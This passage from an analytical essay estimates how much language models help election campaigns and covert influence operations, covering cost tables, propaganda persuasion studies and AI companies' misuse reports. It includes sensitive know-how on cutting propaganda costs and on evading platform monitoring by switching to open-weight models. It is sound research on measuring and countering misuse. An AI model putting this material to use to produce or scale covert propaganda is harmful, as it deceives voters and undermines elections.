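Newer models narrow the cost gap, but not by much. In the immigration test in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the chatbots' effect was 1.5 times the advertisement's, so at an equal discount the advertisement would be 32 times cheaper instead of 48. In the minimum wage test, the chatbots' effect was 2.3 times the advertisement's, which would reduce the gap to 21 times, though the advertisement's result there is less reliable.

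A chatbot could not close the rest of the gap by becoming more persuasive, because its effect would have to be 48 times as large as the advertisement's, and the advertisement already persuaded more than one in eight people in the immigration experiment. Cheaper recruitment would help much more. If voters came to the chatbot on their own, a conversation would cost only the 5 cents needed to run the model, the same as one advertisement view.

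Few voters are likely to start a conversation about politics with a chatbot. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A council candidate can't control what Claude tells those users, and if she built her own chatbot, she would still have to advertise it.

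Campaigns can also recruit people by text message. The figures Wisconsin Public Radio reported for the Wisconsin Supreme Court race work out to one reply for every 110 people texted. If each person got one text at an assumed 3 cents, a conversation cost $3.30, which is within the range for Meta and Prolific. If these conversations won 300 votes, as guessed earlier, each vote cost $110, not counting the fees of the company that ran the system.

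Most such conversations are also short. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of the texting company Vector Political says that 10–20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts. If that was true in Wisconsin, each longer conversation cost $17 to $33. A campaign that bases its estimate on a 14-minute conversation in an experiment should use the cost of a long conversation, not of a reply.

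### AI compared with paid canvassers

The comparison looks very different when the alternative is a person. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes:

£140 × 14 ÷ 60 = £32.67

At £140 an hour, 14 minutes of a professional's time cost about $43, at $1.33 to the pound. The same 14 minutes cost £2.80 with an online worker and £7 with an elite debater, before bonuses. None of these figures includes time spent waiting for a partner. The £140 rate was meant to attract professionals to an experiment, so a campaign would normally pay much less. At $20 an hour, it would pay $4.67 for 14 minutes.

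A model does the same job for very little money. Chen and colleagues paid 5 cents per conversation, and their chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in each. The AI in the contest with experts wrote about 1,900 words, which would cost roughly 35 cents at the same price per word.

The table separates the cost of finding a listener from the cost of delivering the message. It uses the 5-cent model and assumes that text canvassers recruit people through Prolific, as the chatbot does.

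| Method | Finding a listener | Delivering the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | Included | $0.05 |
| Chatbot | $2.34 | $0.05 | $2.39 |
| Canvasser at $20 an hour | $2.34 | $4.67 | $7.01 |
| Canvasser at £140 an hour | $2.34 | $43 | About $46 |

Replacing a canvasser with a model saves almost all of the canvasser's wages but does not reduce the cost of finding someone to listen. An advertisement avoids both costs. Someone waiting to watch a football clip will sit through a 30-second advertisement about a bus line without agreeing to anything, but usually needs a reason, or a small payment, to spend several minutes discussing it. A chatbot can therefore be much cheaper than a canvasser and still cost far more than an advertisement.

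In the experiment, AI was also almost twice as persuasive as the canvassers, so its advantage per persuaded voter is larger than the table shows. That could be a substantial uplift for a campaign that already pays people to text voters. A campaign that relies on volunteers would save their time but not wages, and one that has never held text conversations with voters might do better to buy advertising.

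The table doesn't apply directly to doorstep canvassing, where part of the wage pays for walking between houses. A canvasser who earns $20 an hour and knocks on 15 doors in that time costs $1.33 per door, whether or not anyone answers. A chatbot can't knock on doors, and American rules limit its use in phone calls. Wisconsin Public Radio notes that the Federal Communications Commission acted against AI-generated voice calls after New Hampshire voters received robocalls imitating President Biden in 2024.

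### Small districts and national audiences

A low cost per persuaded voter helps a campaign only if it can reach enough voters at that cost. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500, according to Chen and colleagues. If those users were spread evenly across the country, a council district with 20,000 adults would have about eight of them, too few for the cheapest chatbot in the estimate to be of use to a local candidate.

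Meta ads reach far more people, but few of them want to talk. When Chen and colleagues offered the $1 gift card, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the ad to all 20,000 adults in the district would produce about 177 conversations and persuade nine people, even if the conversations worked as well as in the experiment.

Showing the same 20,000 adults one video advertisement would cost $1,000 and persuade ten people if 1% of the effect remained, or 140 if 14% did. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would also cost $15,000 to produce. Including production raises the cost per persuaded voter from $7 to $114 if 14% of the effect remained, which removes most of the advertisement's advantage over a chatbot. The same $15,000 would make little difference to a campaign spending $1 million on airtime.

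If AI could produce an acceptable video for $1,500, the council candidate's cost would fall to about $18 per persuaded voter. She might gain more from using AI to make an advertisement than from using it to talk to voters.

Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults nationwide would lead to about 1.1 million chatbot conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The chatbot's larger total seems inconsistent with their conclusion that conventional methods are much easier to expand, but the unequal discounts also explain this. If 14% of the effect remained in both cases, YouTube would persuade 294,000 people and the chatbot about 8,000.

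The main obstacle to using chatbots on this scale is getting people to talk to them. Fewer than one in 100 people who saw the invitation had a conversation of even two statements. A campaign might do worse, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations. Money is a smaller obstacle. At the cost per conversation in the gift-card test, 1.1 million conversations would cost about $4 million, or about 0.2% of the $1.9 billion that campaigns spent on online advertising.

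### The most a campaign can save on content

Most campaigns will use a model to write leaflets and emails, not to hold conversations. The saving then depends on how much of the budget goes on content:

share of budget saved = content's share of the budget × reduction in its cost

Suppose content accounts for 10% of a campaign's budget and the other 90% pays for contact with voters, such as postage and airtime. If AI makes content 70% cheaper, the campaign saves 7% of its budget. Putting that money into contact raises contact spending from 90% to 97% of the budget, an increase of about 8%. The table shows how the result changes with content's share of the budget.

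| Content's share | Budget saved if content is 70% cheaper | Extra contact | Extra contact if content is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 7% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 14% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% | 70% | 100% |

The last column shows the most that a model could increase contact. For a campaign in the second row, which includes most campaigns that rely on post, even a perfect model that cost nothing could increase contact by only 11%. The bottom row is closer to an email programme, where the number of addresses on the list usually limits contact, so the campaign may have to spend the saving elsewhere.

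For a campaign with a budget of $100,000, the saving in the second row is $7,000. Spending it on more contact would persuade 70 more voters at $100 each, or about 980 at $7.14 each. Both estimates are probably too high, because a sensible campaign contacts its most promising voters first, so the extra 8% of contact will persuade fewer people per dollar than the rest did.

Making messages more persuasive can be worth more than making them cheaper, because the improvement applies to everything the campaign sends. If content takes up 10% of the budget, making the messages 8% more persuasive gains as many votes as making them 70% cheaper. If AI did both, the campaign would persuade about 16% more voters. Few experiments are large enough to detect an 8% improvement, so a campaign could easily miss one.

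### When both sides use AI

An opponent can buy the same model. Suppose two candidates would each persuade 1,000 voters without AI and 78 more with it. The table shows the first candidate's lead.

| | Opponent doesn't use AI | Opponent uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use AI | 0 | −78 |
| She uses AI | +78 | 0 |

Using AI improves the first candidate's result by 78 votes whatever her opponent does, so her marginal uplift is 78 votes. Her opponent has the same incentive, and if both use AI, neither gains a lead, even though each would lose votes by giving it up. A correct estimate of one campaign's uplift can therefore be a poor guide to how AI affects election outcomes.

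The two sides may even end up slightly worse off. If both spend their savings on advertising in the last weeks before an election, they compete for the same airtime and raise its price, so 8% more money buys less than 8% more contact. Overuse can also make a method less effective for every campaign. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns abused it. Cheap AI replies could encourage campaigns to send more texts, making voters less willing to answer any of them.

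Equal percentage gains don't cancel out if the two campaigns differ in size. If AI increases contact by 8% for both a campaign that persuades 5,000 voters and one that persuades 1,000, the larger one extends its lead by about 320 votes. But a small campaign may gain proportionately more. AEI argues that chatbots could reduce the disadvantage of poorer campaigns by giving them the kind of personal contact that used to require large budgets and staff. In the earlier example, a model gained ten votes for the candidate with no leaflet and none for the one with a professional leaflet, so AI would help the weaker side in a council race between them.

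One side may also adopt the tools sooner. Experts told NPR that Republicans have been adopting AI faster than Democrats in the 2026 campaigns. Eric Wilson, who trains Republican campaigners to use it, suggested that Democrats worry more about AI's effects on jobs and the environment. This kind of advantage can decide a close race, but it lasts only until the other party catches up.

Even the same tool may work better for one side. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 26.2 percentage points when it argued for the two liberal policies and by 11.8 when it argued against them. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so the two figures come from different groups of people. Opponents of the policies may have been easier to persuade than supporters.

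Finally, AI companies could decide which side benefits. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone depends on the same few models, the companies that control them can choose which positions the models will argue for. A council candidate whose model refuses to criticise a bus contract could switch to another or download one. If every good model refused, the two sides' gains would no longer cancel out, and she would have to go back to relying on the template and the relative who writes well.

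## Estimating uplift to covert influence operations

Like an election campaign, a covert influence operation pays for writing and for reaching people, but it also pays for hiding who is behind it. Its writers may earn only a few dollars an hour, so a language model would replace much cheaper labour than the consultants candidates hire. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a model could still save.

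### The cost of writing a post

Musser took wages and workloads from journalists' reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at roughly $3 to $10 an hour. Cyber Front Z, a group apparently linked to it, offered between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour in 2022 and expected 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts had to write only five or six posts an hour. From these figures, Musser calculated that a post costs between 6 cents and $1.91 to write, and 44 cents on average.

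If the operation uses a model, a person reviews its drafts and publishes the usable ones. This is cheaper than writing by hand when:

(w/(aL) + c) / p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. Reviewing a draft is a times as fast as writing a post, generating a draft costs c, and a share p of the drafts are usable. The left side is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, divided by p because the operation also pays for the drafts it throws away.

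Suppose a handwritten post costs 44 cents, reviewing is five times as fast as writing, each draft costs 1 cent to generate and half the drafts are usable:

($0.44/5 + $0.01) / 0.5 = $0.196

A post then costs about 20 cents, about 55% less. The table shows how these figures change with draft quality and review speed.

| Review speed | Usable drafts | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast as writing | 50% | 46 cents | None (5% dearer) |
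| 5 times | 25% | 39 cents | 11% |
| 5 times | 50% | 20 cents | 55% |
| 5 times | 95% | 10 cents | 77% |
| 10 times | 95% | 6 cents | 87% |
| No review | All published | 1 cent | 98% |

Across 10,000 random combinations of plausible values, Musser found that a model starts to save money, on average, when 25% of its drafts are usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). If 75% are usable, a campaign of 10 million posts saves about $3 million, but the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Most of the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from a, which Musser varied from 2 to 10. That range is based on studies of programmers, who may check code more carefully than a propagandist checks a tweet.

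Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so more of their drafts should be usable and each should take less time to check. Lower prices matter much less, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. If the model in the worked example were free, a post would still cost almost 18 cents. Once nearly every draft is usable, the only way to save much more is to review less or not at all. Musser thought in 2023 that most operations would still want a person to check each post, but some now run with very little checking.

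### Costs other than writing

The formula covers only the writing. Musser points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. Cheap posts are of little use to an operation whose accounts have no followers or keep getting suspended.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives some idea of what a whole operation costs. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network with a large Telegram following, asked for help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, and one proposal included local agents and large public events. If a $600,000 project included 100,000 posts, writing them by hand would cost $44,000 at Musser's average. A model that saved 55% of that would cut the total budget by about 4%.

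Many propagandists can also copy articles, which takes less work than writing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank whose website ranked countries by their "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. A model can't save much work when the articles are copied. It could still improve on copying by producing text that has the desired slant and that investigators can't trace with a simple search.

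### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on what happens when a real operation switches from copying to AI comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of DC Weekly. This website posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked operation. Until September 20, 2023, it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because some articles accidentally included notes from the model.

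Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before the switch. They excluded a slump in the two months just before the switch; including it would have made the increase look larger. The articles also covered a wider range of topics after the switch, with more about guns, crime and international news.

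To compare persuasiveness, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans in a survey experiment. Reading an article made participants substantially more likely to agree with its main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the website about equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

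The human baseline in this experiment consisted of articles copied from people who write partisan news for a living, so GPT-3's rewritten versions roughly matched professional work. But with only ten articles from each period, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

The increase in volume is harder to attribute to AI. Wack and colleagues had no similar site that kept copying for comparison, and they acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time, such as by hiring more staff. The war between Israel and Hamas also began less than three weeks after the switch and gave every news site more to publish. Nobody outside the operation knows how many hours of work went into the site before or after the switch, so 2.4 measures output rather than productivity.

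More articles did not necessarily mean more influence either. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine, so that it could pass off invented stories as real reporting. One of these falsely claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The operation may have gained more from that story than from thousands of rewritten articles, though the site would have been less convincing without them.

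### Whether AI-written propaganda persuades

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested GPT-3 against real propaganda in a larger survey experiment. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had links to Russia or Iran. One contained the false claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each subject. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans read some of the articles and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each.

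Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's version persuaded people, but its uplift over the original propaganda was −3.9 percentage points.

A little human help closed most of the gap between the AI articles and the original propaganda. Agreement was 45.6% without the two of 18 AI articles that didn't make the intended claim, and 46.4% when a fluent English speaker improved GPT-3's instructions. Neither result differed significantly from the 47.4% for the original propaganda.

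Goldstein and colleagues also report that agreement reached 52.7% with improved instructions and only the best of the three articles on each subject. That figure is probably too high, because they used the same survey answers to pick the best articles and to measure their effect, so some of the chosen articles probably scored well by chance.

GPT-3 is an old model, and a current one would probably write better propaganda. The original propaganda was also a weak baseline. It contained typing and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought it was well written. An operation whose staff write poor English could therefore gain a good deal from AI, while one that employs native speakers would gain less.

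As with campaign messages, the roughly 20-point effect would probably be much smaller outside a survey. The articles also covered subjects, such as Syrian oil, that most participants had probably thought little about.

### How investigators grade an operation's reach

Researchers don't run survey experiments on most influence operations. Investigators usually grade them instead on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far the content spreads. Nimmo designed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* so that researchers could compare operations as they discovered them.

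| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Posts praising Kenya's energy minister |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content | Pro-Russian articles in African news outlets under an invented academic's name |
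| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | DC Weekly's yacht story would probably qualify |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the operations discussed here |

The first four examples use the AI companies' own ratings. The Breakout Scale's great advantage is that it needs only public information. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, analysts can use it without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted.

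The categories describe how content spreads rather than how many people see it. OpenAI placed an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten likes, comments or shares. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put that operation in Category Three because mainstream outlets had not repeated its content. Estimating how many votes or opinions an operation changed therefore requires audience figures as well as the category.

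### Operations that AI companies have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on influence operations that used their models. The largest recent collection is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes nine cases. Anthropic rated one Category One, three Category Two, three Category Three and one Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude to edit and translate the news. The table shows six operations from the two companies' 2026 reports.

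| Operation | What AI did | What people did | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Chose the audiences and political slants, set up sites and accounts | Little visible engagement (Category Two) |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts, and helped to grade employees | Supplied topics and talking points, ran the station | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets (Category Four) |
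| False news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Wrote at least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | One person built and ran the system | Videos on several channels, no sign of wider reach (Category Three) |
| Posts linked to Rybar (OpenAI) | Wrote and translated posts and comments | Planned campaigns, ran accounts | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per post (Category Three) |
| Chinese police-linked "cyber special operations" (OpenAI) | ChatGPT edited reports, and other models reportedly helped with monitoring, translation and content | Hundreds of staff posted and harassed critics | Little engagement with most posts found (not rated) |
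| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Built the website and filled it with copied articles | Few views for most posts, 10,000–20,000 followers for related Telegram channels (Category Three) |

In most of these cases, people used AI to write, translate or edit content, but decided the message themselves and controlled the channels for publishing it. The Kenyan operation in the earlier table followed the same pattern. One person used Claude to turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 posts, and used the same method to advertise shops.

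The French agency shows how large the gain in output can be. Rewriting 8,913 articles by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 4,500 hours and cost about $22,000 at $5 an hour or $89,000 at $20. The agency would also have had to find people who could write in some 20 languages. AI probably made the project affordable. But Anthropic found little sign that real people were reading the articles, so the uplift in influence by then was probably close to zero.

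The operations with the widest genuine reach already had an audience. The Russian mercenary company Wagner set up Radio Lengo Songo, the station in the Central African Republic, in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. Russian state media also had channels and viewers before anyone there used Claude. Anthropic judges that Claude raised one employee's output well beyond what that person could have produced alone. It could not determine what share of the outlets' total output involved AI, and a broadcaster with paid editors would have filled its schedule anyway. Claude may save considerable staff time even if listeners hear much the same propaganda as before.

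Rybar provides something close to a natural experiment on audience size. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven tweets in a single batch, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different account. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets weren't identical or randomly assigned to accounts, but wording is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 times. An operation that wanted more readers would have gained far more from a popular account than from a better model.

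The Chinese case offers rare evidence of what happens when a model refuses to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report that showed that what was clearly the same campaign had gone ahead without its help. The uplift from ChatGPT's planning would therefore have been small, at least for an organisation with hundreds of experienced staff, though a lone operator might have given up after the refusal.

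The user's reports also suggest that AI had not replaced those staff. One mentioned 300 operators in a single province, even though teams there were reportedly experimenting with their own models. According to another, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. By the operation's own count, fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

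### What the reports leave out

These cases are far from a random sample, so they don't establish that AI adds little to influence operations. Each company sees only its own users and reports only on those it catches. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases.

Suppose that 80 of 100 influence operations are ineffective and 20 are effective. If companies catch half of the ineffective ones and a tenth of the effective ones, which may hide better, they find 40 ineffective operations and two effective ones. Fewer than 5% of the operations in their reports would then be effective, compared with 20% of all operations.

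The opposite bias is also possible, because an operation that reaches many people is more likely to attract investigators. Anthropic began looking into the Central African radio operation after a tip from a group that tracks Wagner, and OpenAI found the invented academic's articles after a lead from Meta. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

AI companies cannot see what operators do with open-weight models on their own computers. The Chinese user's reports mentioned two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI learned this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports. Some operations also spread their work across several companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company increasingly found users who seemed to rely on several models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after the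 company exposed it and used other companies' tools to make videos. Each company may then see a small, harmless-looking part of a larger effort.

For the same reason, banning an operation from one company's model may not hinder it much. Musser estimated that even perfect monitoring would cost the operators of a 10-million-post campaign less than $250,000 if they could switch to an open model that was 90% as reliable, because they would switch before the cost rose any higher. With no open model available, monitoring could cost them $1 million to $3.5 million. Better open models have probably lowered the $250,000 limit since then.

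Low reach can also result from the ban itself. Anthropic stopped several operations, including the French agency's, before they had time to build an audience, so their small audiences are weak evidence of how many people they would have reached. Once content leaves the model, the companies also have to search for it on public platforms, where they can miss posts that the platforms have already removed, as well as anything sent privately.

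Even complete figures for views and likes would not measure persuasion, because the same view count is compatible with a large effect or almost none. In the survey experiment, reading a GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19.1 points. If the Rybar tweet with 150,000 views had 1% of that effect per view, it would have persuaded about 290 people. If it had 14%, the median expert guess for how much of a video advertisement's effect remains outside an experiment, it would have persuaded about 4,000. Both figures are probably too high, since a tweet is much shorter than an article, some views came from people who scrolled past, and many followers of a pro-Russian account already agreed with it.

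Some operations don't need a large audience. In one of Anthropic's cases, which it rated Category Two, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. Going by the experiments on conversations with AI, a few dozen such exchanges might change more minds than thousands of unread posts. In another case, an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver to a roomful of diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council.

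*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works well for operations that try to go viral, but less well for those that depend on personal contact or joining a community. It proposes a framework that also counts individual conversations between people and AI. This seems right, and it matters more for AI than for older technology, because holding many private conversations used to require many people.

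The scale is also a poor measure of harassment. According to the Chinese user's reports, some dissidents had become less active, or had given up entirely, after sustained attacks online and offline. OpenAI could not confirm most of these claims. If they are true, the operation achieved its aim even though almost nobody except the victims read its posts.

Finally, the companies benefit from appearing vigilant and from readers believing that the misuse they found did little damage. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes attacks on the company's own industry. One Chinese campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and accounts connected to another falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI nevertheless rated the activity Category One and found little or no engagement with most posts. The low rating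 makes its account more believable, since the company had a reason to exaggerate the threat.

### Whether independent evidence agrees

The evidence only partly supports a common reply to these objections, which is that researchers with no connection to AI companies also find that influence operations reach few people. If that finding held generally, the gaps in the companies' reports would matter less.

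Covert operations sometimes reach many people, with or without AI. The best-known example predates language models. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 American election. It had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. More recently, DC Weekly's yacht story, part of a covert operation that independent researchers helped to expose, also reached a large audience.

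A stronger version of the reply is that influence operations rarely change many minds. Musser cites research suggesting that exposure to them has relatively small effects. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* cites evidence that most exposure to such content reinforces what voters already believe. But it calls the research on generative AI inconclusive, and researchers still disagree about what the 2016 operation achieved. Ordinary campaign advertising has small effects, so covert posts are unlikely to have large ones, especially on voters who have already chosen a party. This comparison is weaker evidence for obscure subjects, on which a single article moved opinion by about 20 points in the survey experiment.

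The 2016 figures also show what an operation could do without AI. The 400 employees produced 1,000 items a week, an average of two or three each. Many presumably did other work, but on these numbers the writing was a small part of the effort. A model that wrote all 1,000 items would have saved the Agency some wages without giving it any more Facebook accounts. Social media companies have since put more resources into removing such networks, so a modern operation would probably find it harder to reach 126 million people, even with much better writing.

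Independent researchers also miss operations, since they mostly find those that leave public traces. If their methods were independent of the companies', comparing the two groups' lists would give a rough estimate of how many operations both had missed. Suppose a company finds 20 operations, researchers find 15, and five appear on both lists. The researchers have found a quarter of the company's cases, so they have probably found about a quarter of all cases, which implies a total of about 60. The two lists together contain 30, so about 30 more would remain undiscovered.

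In practice, the two groups share tips, which makes their lists overlap more. If sharing raised the overlap from five operations to ten, the same calculation would give a total of 30, with only five missing from both lists. Agreement between companies and outside researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

Counting operations would still not measure their effects. As SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues, that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Such a comparison is difficult for a covert operation but sometimes possible. The Central African station broadcasts on FM, so some towns can hear it and others nearby can't. Researchers could survey both groups of towns before and after a station like this begins using AI. If opinions then moved further towards Russia in the towns within range than in the others, the extra movement would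 be an estimate of the uplift. The estimate would be rough, because the station might hire better presenters in the same year and a survey in a few dozen towns could detect only a large effect.

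## Reading the evidence from recent elections

A council candidate who uses a language model and wins by 200 votes might have won by 190 without it, or by 210. The election happens only once, so nobody can observe the result without the model. National results are also hard to interpret, because if both parties gain equally from AI, their gains cancel out and AI appears to have had no effect.

Claims about what AI did in recent elections therefore rely on indirect evidence, mostly of the four kinds in the table.

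| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption surveys | How many campaigns use AI, and for which tasks | Whether the work became better or cheaper |
| Spending records | The least that campaigns paid AI companies | Free accounts, subscriptions that consultants pay for, and any savings |
| Content counts | How much recognisable AI content circulated | Text that nobody can identify as AI-written, and its effect on readers |
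| Comparisons across races | Whether candidates who used AI did better | Whether AI was the reason |

Comparing races can give a misleading estimate of uplift, although it seems to come closest to measuring it. Candidates choose whether to use AI, and the qualities that lead them to use it may also win votes. Suppose that well-run council campaigns average 55% of the vote, badly run ones average 45%, and AI has no effect. If 70 of the 100 candidates who use AI have well-run campaigns, compared with 30 of the 100 who don't use it, the AI users will average 52% and the others 48%, so AI will appear to add 4 points.

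The bias can also make language models look less effective than they are, because a candidate who is far behind has more reason to try something new. The three presidential candidates who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves in the 2024 race all lost, but they would very probably have lost anyway.

Party differences make the comparison even harder. Axios reports that the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though they may use Gemini for coding, data analysis and some other tasks. Comparing heavy and light users of AI in 2026 therefore partly means comparing Republicans with Democrats. In a year when voters swing towards the Democrats, AI would seem to lose votes even if it helped every candidate who used it.

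A researcher can adjust for party, money and past results, but not easily for a candidate's energy or judgement. A party could solve this problem by choosing at random which candidates get a free AI tool, but detecting even a 2-point gain would take about 390 candidates in each group, as calculated earlier.

### How many consultants use AI

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed its members about AI in spring 2025 and again in March 2026. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) compares 200 responses from the first survey with 213 from the second.

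| Share of consultants who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at least daily | 34% | 57% |
| Use it at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| Call it very effective in improving their work | 24% | 35% |
| Name summarising large amounts of text among its most valuable uses | 24% | 37% |
| Name writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals | 26% | 20% |
| Think AI played a very significant role in campaigns over the past year | 9% | 20% |

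If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in daily use would run from about 14 to 32 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But members chose whether to answer, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. In 2026, 57% of respondents were owners or partners of their firms and 38% worked in the Washington area, so the survey is a poor guide to what a council candidate's relatives are doing.

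Consultants mostly value AI for internal work. The share who named summarising rose by 13 points, while the fall for emails and appeals is small enough to be chance. Voters never see internal work such as summaries of an opponent's speeches. If the main effect of AI is that a firm's staff work shorter hours, neither a count of advertisements nor a study of voters will detect it.

Opinions about AI's importance are weaker evidence than reports of use. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*, 43% of consultants in the 2025 survey thought AI had played a moderate role in the 2024 election, and just as many thought its role had been minimal. In 2026, 48% of consultants who used AI daily described its role in campaigns as mostly positive, compared with 22% of other consultants. Daily use may have shown them AI's value, or consultants who already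 liked AI may have been more likely to use it daily.

Other surveys give higher figures. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) mentions one from the summer of 2026 in which 87% of campaigns and strategists were using AI in their work. A campaign that had used ChatGPT once to edit a press release could truthfully say it used AI, so comparisons between surveys depend on whether they asked about daily, weekly or any use.

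### What spending records miss

Campaign filings show much less AI use than the surveys do. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* found that candidates and political groups in Texas were paying for AI tools, in some cases relatively small amounts. It also found large sums of outside spending tied to the AI industry. This outside spending is the industry's own attempt to influence politics, so anyone who searches filings for the names of AI companies and their backers has to separate it from what campaigns pay for software.

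Congressional offices show a similar pattern, although they are not campaigns. CNBC could trace only $113,740 in payments to AI companies by all House offices and committees in the twelve months to March 31, 2026, as reported by Quartz (2026). Of that, $100,580 went to ChatGPT in 798 transactions averaging about $126, enough for roughly six months of one $20-a-month subscription. The total excluded free accounts and AI features that came with other software.

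Campaign records have the same gaps, and a larger one because they don't show what consultants spend on AI. In the AAPC survey, 82% of consultants said their firm paid for AI tools. Suppose a firm with 25 clients buys $20-a-month subscriptions for ten employees. It spends $200 a month, or $8 per client, and recovers the money through its ordinary fees. Each client's filing then lists a payment to the firm but none to an AI company. Federal campaigns also don't have to itemise payments to a supplier until these exceed $200 in an election cycle, which takes eleven months with a single $20 subscription.

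Even a complete record would show only what campaigns paid for AI, not what it was worth to them. In the email example at the start, the campaign spent $100 on a model and a volunteer to check its work instead of paying a writer $2,000. If the model had been free, the uplift would have been larger even though recorded spending would have been lower. Low spending is therefore compatible with either a small or a large uplift.

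### AI companies' rules on campaigning

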